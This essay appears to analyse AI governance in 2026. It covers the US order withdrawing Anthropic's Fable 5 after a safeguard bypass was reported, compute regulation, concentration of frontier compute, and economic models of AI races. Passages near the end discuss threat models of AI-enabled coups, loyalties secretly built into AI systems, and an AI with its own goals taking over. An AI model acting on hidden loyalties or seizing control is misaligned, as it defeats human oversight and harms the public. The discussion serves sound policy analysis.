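The government still had a reason to worry. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than almost any human expert. Someone who had found one gap in Fable's safeguards might have found a larger one next. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. But the repair was fairly modest. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it reports that government testers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily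 strong. The public evidence therefore makes a clearer case for asking for a quick fix than for withdrawing the model worldwide for almost three weeks.

Amazon's report seems unlikely to have been an attempt to hurt a rival. Although Amazon competes with Anthropic, it also gains a lot from Anthropic's success.

### Why one letter was enough

Anthropic controls access to every authorised copy of its newest models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude, but only with Anthropic's agreement, so one government letter to Anthropic was enough to remove Fable from their platforms too. The government could restrict the newest models of every leading American developer with a few more letters or phone calls.

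Developers also have good reasons to give in quickly. Anthropic owed large sums for chips whether or not it could sell Fable, and a long court case would have made it harder to attract customers and investors. OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to Anthropic, limited GPT-5.6 after a request rather than an order, though it said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

A restriction is also harder on customers when there are few developers. From June 26 to June 30, the newest models of both OpenAI and Anthropic were available only to approved organisations or to nobody. With twenty comparable developers, customers could more easily have switched to another.

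This approach works much less well for open-weight models, and the administration left them out of its framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after the weights are public, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

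### Regulating the chips instead

One such chokepoint may be computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the case for regulating it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. People can copy data and algorithms for almost nothing, but chips are physical objects with four useful properties:

- Governments can detect large amounts of compute, because big data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide.
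- They can exclude people from it by blocking a sale or having a cloud company close an account.
- They can count it, in chips or in the number of operations used to train a model.
- They can regulate it through a small number of companies, since so few make the most advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them.

A government could use these properties to find out who is training large models, give more chips to projects it favours, or cut off a developer that breaks the law. If Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable, for example, the government could have tried to order its cloud companies to stop running it. Sastry and colleagues warned that such powers could also threaten privacy, slow useful work and concentrate power. They recommended exempting small amounts of compute.

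*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 is above the threshold and the almost equally capable Kimi K2.5 is below it.

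Counting operations would not have helped with Fable and Mythos either, because they came from the same training and so had the same compute, and the dispute was about their safeguards. Small amounts of compute are also hard to police. A group can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 H100s, which use far too little electricity to stand out the way a frontier developer's data centre does. Compute is therefore more useful for finding and stopping very large training projects than for deciding which finished models are safe to use.

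### When developers choose who gets a model

Anthropic had restricted its own models before the government did. In April 2026 it judged an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave access to only a few dozen organisations, through Project Glasswing. These organisations included security companies and large technology firms, which could use the model to find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported.

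This gave defenders a useful head start, but it also gave an advantage to the companies Anthropic picked. A small security firm outside the programme had to compete without the best tool and had no public body to appeal to. Anthropic can restrict only its own models, so a customer it turns away can try OpenAI, whereas the government can restrict both companies' models.

Developers can also keep a model for internal use. OpenAI's researchers use models before release, and the June order does not limit how long a developer may do so. But Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models. Rozenshtein pointed out that restricting foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. On June 26, Lutnick allowed the foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again.

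### Protection from attacks and protection from favouritism

The best argument for letting the government stop releases is that a cyberattack harms people who never agreed to the risk. An attacker using Fable can take down the computer systems of a hospital that has never bought anything from Anthropic. A company that earns money from the model should not be the only judge of whether that risk is acceptable. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, and Conner accepts that the action against the company's models may have been legitimate.

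But he and other critics object to how the government used its power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary because no formal test or agreed threshold came before it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

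Secrecy makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. This doesn't prove the order was a punishment. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that officials were worried about hacking in general, although it wasn't an order like the one Anthropic received. Conner worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other.

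The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on August 1, but it did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on September 1 to obtain the rules, their legal basis and the names of participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

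Two cases in one month are not enough to show that every new model needs approval, and developers have released several stronger models since. But Conner's description fits the release of GPT-5.6 fairly well, since OpenAI waited for clearance before launching it broadly. In one respect, developers have less security than they would under formal licensing. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks to test Fable's safeguards, but three days after release it lost the right to offer the model.

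Reviews could also cause a delay of up to 30 days, nearly half of the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed frontier when its weights came out. The delay may be shorter, because developers can do their own final tests during the review.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model and that Congress then write them into law. Conner wants any restriction to be temporary, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic is developing a scale for the severity of safeguard failures with several companies, including Amazon. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the technique that led to the order would score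 very low on the first factor, but a company under investigation should not be the one to rate the severity of its own case.

Clearer rules would help foreign customers less than American ones, because Congress could still treat foreigners differently. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile, and HSF Kramer advises companies to plan for suddenly losing access to an American model. A firm in Toronto could keep an open-weight model ready as a substitute, though it would be somewhat weaker.

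## How many organisations could control the most powerful systems

The Commerce Department could withdraw Fable 5 with one letter because a single company controlled it. Few other companies have the chips to build and run a comparable model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

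| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for these five is about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 equal-sized developers. That is above the threshold for a highly concentrated market, but the minimum for five firms is 2,000, so a score of 2,220 mostly means that they are fairly similar in size. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the others at their medians, the index would be about 2,450, or 4.1 equal-sized developers.

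The ranges are wide because only OpenAI has published its capacity over time, and it did so in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into chips, using the mix of GPUs that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives nearly the same result. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI may have had reasons to understate that figure.

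Google and Meta own plenty of chips but use many of them to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and Google also rents some out. Epoch AI estimates that Google had the equivalent of 3.4 million Nvidia H100 chips running, half of them for its cloud business. It guesses that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent of the total.

### If two developers keep growing faster than the rest

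The five developers together had about 38 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running. If new chips take six months to come into use instead of three, about 12 million were running and the share was 51 percent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the share was probably under half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, open-weight models, and models for images, biology or robotics.

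OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 percent between them and both trends continued. After *t* years, their share would be:

share = 20 percent × (4 / 3)^*t*

The result is 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. It would pass 100 percent after about 5.6 years, so the trends can't both last that long. The share is also very sensitive to small changes in growth:

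| Starting share | Developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Share after 2.5 years | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4-fold | 3-fold | 41% | 84% |
| 15% | 4-fold | 3-fold | 31% | 63% |
| 20% | 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 25% | 32% |

The last row is close to OpenAI's own plans. The company expected to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of power capacity in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year. Its computing power would then grow about 3.3-fold a year if chips keep improving at the same rate.

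The chips' owners could also stop the trend by limiting how much computing power they rent out. Google and Meta own around a third of the world's AI computing power. Even if every other owner rented everything to OpenAI and Anthropic, Google and Meta would have to rent them about half of theirs for the two to reach 84 percent of the total. Google and Meta would then be giving most of the market to their rivals.

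Money is also a limit. Once the leading developers use nearly all the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's chip supply. Epoch AI calculates that to sustain fourfold growth, the industry would then have to more than double its investment every year. Investment would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8 percent of the world's current output.

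Evidence from 2026 suggests the two developers' share grew. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion in the second quarter alone, close to the $6.8 billion it paid for cloud computing in all of 2025. But some of that money went on higher rents, so spending can triple without the number of chips tripling. Epoch AI has no formal forecast of either company's computing power at the end of 2026.

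SpaceX, by contrast, has agreed to rent computing power to other AI companies. Besides its agreements with Anthropic, it will provide Google with 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 for $920 million a month under a rental agreement, and it has a smaller contract with the start-up Reflection AI. It is also expanding its data centres, so its own AI developers may still end up with more chips than before.

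### Who can train, run, cut off or withdraw a model

Computing power is only one way to count the organisations with control over frontier AI. The number depends on what they can do:

| Power | Who had it in late 2026 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | the five developers above | 5 |
| Train a model about seven months behind or less | those five, plus Moonshot, Z.ai, Amazon and perhaps a few others | 8 or more |
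| Run a closed frontier model for many customers | the five developers, plus Amazon and Microsoft | 7 |
| Run a downloaded model such as Kimi | anyone who can rent about 24 H100s | no fixed limit |
| Cut off a developer's chips | the companies that own them | a handful per developer |
| Order a model withdrawn everywhere | the US government for American models, China's for Chinese ones | 2 |

Chip owners vary in how easily they could stop a developer. Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the chips they use, so no cloud company could shut down their models. OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for computing power in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's own chips drew about half of the power used by all of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025, so Amazon could have severely disrupted Anthropic but not stopped it completely. Doing so would also have broken Amazon's contract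 and damaged its investment in Anthropic. TSMC and ASML could keep a developer from getting new chips, but neither can switch off chips already in use.

Many countries can ban a model at home, as the European Union could under its laws. Only the government with authority over the developer can easily have the model withdrawn everywhere, and even that government can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

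More names in this table don't always mean that power is more widely shared. An additional developer gives customers another choice. An additional company that can cut off an existing developer may restrain one that behaves dangerously, but it doesn't give customers more choice. An additional government that can order a withdrawal could use that power to protect the public or to silence one of its critics.

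The first three rows of the table don't include the billion people who use AI chatbots, because users can't retrain a model, decide who else gets it, or keep the old version when the developer replaces it. The people using Fable 5 had no say in its withdrawal. Users do have influence as customers, because a developer that treats them badly may lose them to a rival. But Marciniak points out that several competing models may depend on the same cloud or chip supplier, so switching models doesn't always free a customer from the company with the power.

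### Why more developers may mean a faster race

Several economists have modelled races between companies to build very powerful AI that could cause a catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers the period from AI that automates the engineering of new models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Devoting more helps it reach the end of this period sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the business of every developer.

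A developer accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The smallest reduction a developer will accept is:

required reduction = *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

In the formula, *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, *κ* is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning (0.075), and *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain (0.5 with three developers). With three developers, the formula gives 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent. If all three followed a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent would be enough.

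The difference has two sources. Each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the rest falls on its rivals. Each developer also hopes to take the prize from its rivals, which can't work when everyone speeds up or slows down together.

| | Required reduction per month of delay | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
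| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose *κ* so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capabilities. If the assumed chance is 25 percent instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. If it is below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* produces the assumed race. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, though the surveys don't ask about development at full speed.

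Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In their model, when more firms share a fixed amount of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers can therefore make people better off in some versions of the model.

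In Gan's model, one careful developer can't reduce the risk of catastrophe much alone. If it almost stops capability research, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent.

Complete openness does much better, because if every developer published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Kimi falls far short of this because Moonshot publishes finished models rather than each discovery as it makes it. The leading American developers publish much less. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published discoveries without following the same rules.

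### Whether a few rivals can agree to slow down

A small number of developers should find it easier to negotiate. On September 29, 2026, Nvidia and the companies behind all five developers in Epoch AI's estimates signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee.

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development, so Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race, although audits could still make development safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that voluntary safety measures work in the long term, and warns that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to less careful rivals. An agreement to slow down could also conflict with competition law, which normally forbids rivals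 from agreeing to restrict what they offer.

The heads of these companies say they would like to develop AI more slowly. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce one. In September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI's abilities so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

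In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show when such a pause could work. In their model of two firms, more advanced technology brings more profit but also more risk of a disaster that ends both businesses. Suppose the risk has grown so much that each firm would rather stop if the other did too. If one stops and the other sees this immediately, it no longer has a rival to keep up with, so it stops as well. The first firm knows this, so it can safely stop.

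If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the firm that stops first may fall too far behind before the other reacts, so both may keep racing until disaster. Neither wants to stop first when each thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. Better monitoring can make things worse at moderate levels of trust between the firms, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's stop has a reason to wait for it.

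Two developers aren't necessarily safer than five. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for stopping also works with more than two firms if everyone can see what the others do. In practice, though, five companies are harder to watch than two, and nobody outside Google knows to within a factor of two how much computing power DeepMind uses.

Developers that are falling behind may be the most dangerous. In an experiment where people chose between safe and unsafe development in an imaginary AI race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. But competition can also delay releases, because a firm may wait to learn from a rival's mistakes, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci point out in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026).

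### More chances for a mistake, and more chances to catch one

With many developers, the least careful one may decide what happens to everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of *N* developers makes the mistake is:

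chance = 1 − 0.95^*N*

That is 5 percent for one developer, 23 percent for five and 64 percent for twenty. With fewer developers, a safety inspector also has fewer places to visit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that the developers most willing to ignore safety may be the first to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

The same arithmetic can favour having more developers. If a company with no rivals hides a dangerous feature in its model, there is no other developer to discover it. If the company has four rivals, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of discovering the feature, the chance that at least one does is 76 percent.

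The researchers Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that a small group could use AI to seize power in a country. A coup normally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems did that work, the group would need far fewer people. The leaders of a company or government could order the systems to obey only them, or the group could have much better AI than anyone trying to stop it. Someone could also secretly build loyalty into the systems, and such hidden features are one of the researchers' main worries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a country's enemies, people at the companies that build its automated military, or politicians already in office could take control of that military.

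One objection is that a group attempting such a coup would have to trust its AI with enormous power. If the AI had its own goals, that power would make it much easier for the AI to take over instead. Preventing such coups may therefore also reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Another objection is that spreading AI among many developers to prevent a coup means more of them take risks with systems they may not be able to control.

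Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, weighs the dangers of a single project against those of several competing ones. A single project would remove competition between Western companies, but it would have more resources, closer ties to the US government and no rival experts to expose misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, since no competitor would sell anything similar. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power, though they stress that they are very unsure.

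Competition doesn't guarantee wide access either, as Anthropic's restricted release of an earlier Mythos model showed. But each company knows that a rival may release an equally good model within months, so it can't profitably keep its own to itself for long.

A single Western project might not end the race with China, which could respond by combining its own projects or trying harder to steal the Western model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common argument that each country should race whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes the other country more likely to race too and increases the chance of an accident that harms both, so a country may be better off holding back.

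Unlike Hadshar and Davidson, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favours one project with a monopoly on developing AGI, run by several countries so that the leading one can't become a dictatorship. A project could also limit itself to building the basic model while private companies adapt it and compete to sell it. Hadshar and Davidson suggest something similar, but warn that a government can abolish such rules more easily than it can abolish a rival company.

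### Whether the developer with the most chips is in control

A large share of the world's computing power does not guarantee a lead in AI, and companies can come close to the frontier without one. OpenAI had almost 50 percent more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, but a year later Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka used. Meta had about a million H100-equivalents and spent $15 billion to bring in the head of Scale AI, but it was still trying to catch up in 2026. Moonshot came within 64 days of the frontier with far less computing power.

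An article in Lawfare argues that a lead in AI is hard to keep because knowledge leaks and rivals can quickly copy a model's abilities. Customers can also switch models without losing touch with other users, unlike people who leave a social network. Moonshot's success supports this argument, though a company that only follows the leaders never controls the newest model.

Computing power may matter more as AI takes over more work, because a developer whose agents do much of its research can use extra chips almost like extra employees. If OpenAI and Anthropic really had 84 percent of the world's computing power, they could run about five times as many agents as everyone else combined, assuming equally efficient models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a company or country might then make a temporary lead permanent, for example by filing huge numbers of patents or shaping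 regulation in its favour.

The number of organisations doesn't show how many people make the decisions in each one. At Anthropic, for example, the founders share control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A developer where one person could decide everything would be more dangerous than one of the same size with strong internal checks.

Chip owners have power that the estimates of use don't show. If Google stopped renting out chips and gave DeepMind every chip it had running at the end of 2025, DeepMind would have had almost twice as much computing power as OpenAI. Google's contracts with customers make that unlikely, and the company would have to neglect search and advertising, which pay for most of what it does. But Google could still shift some chips to DeepMind much faster than OpenAI could build a new data centre.
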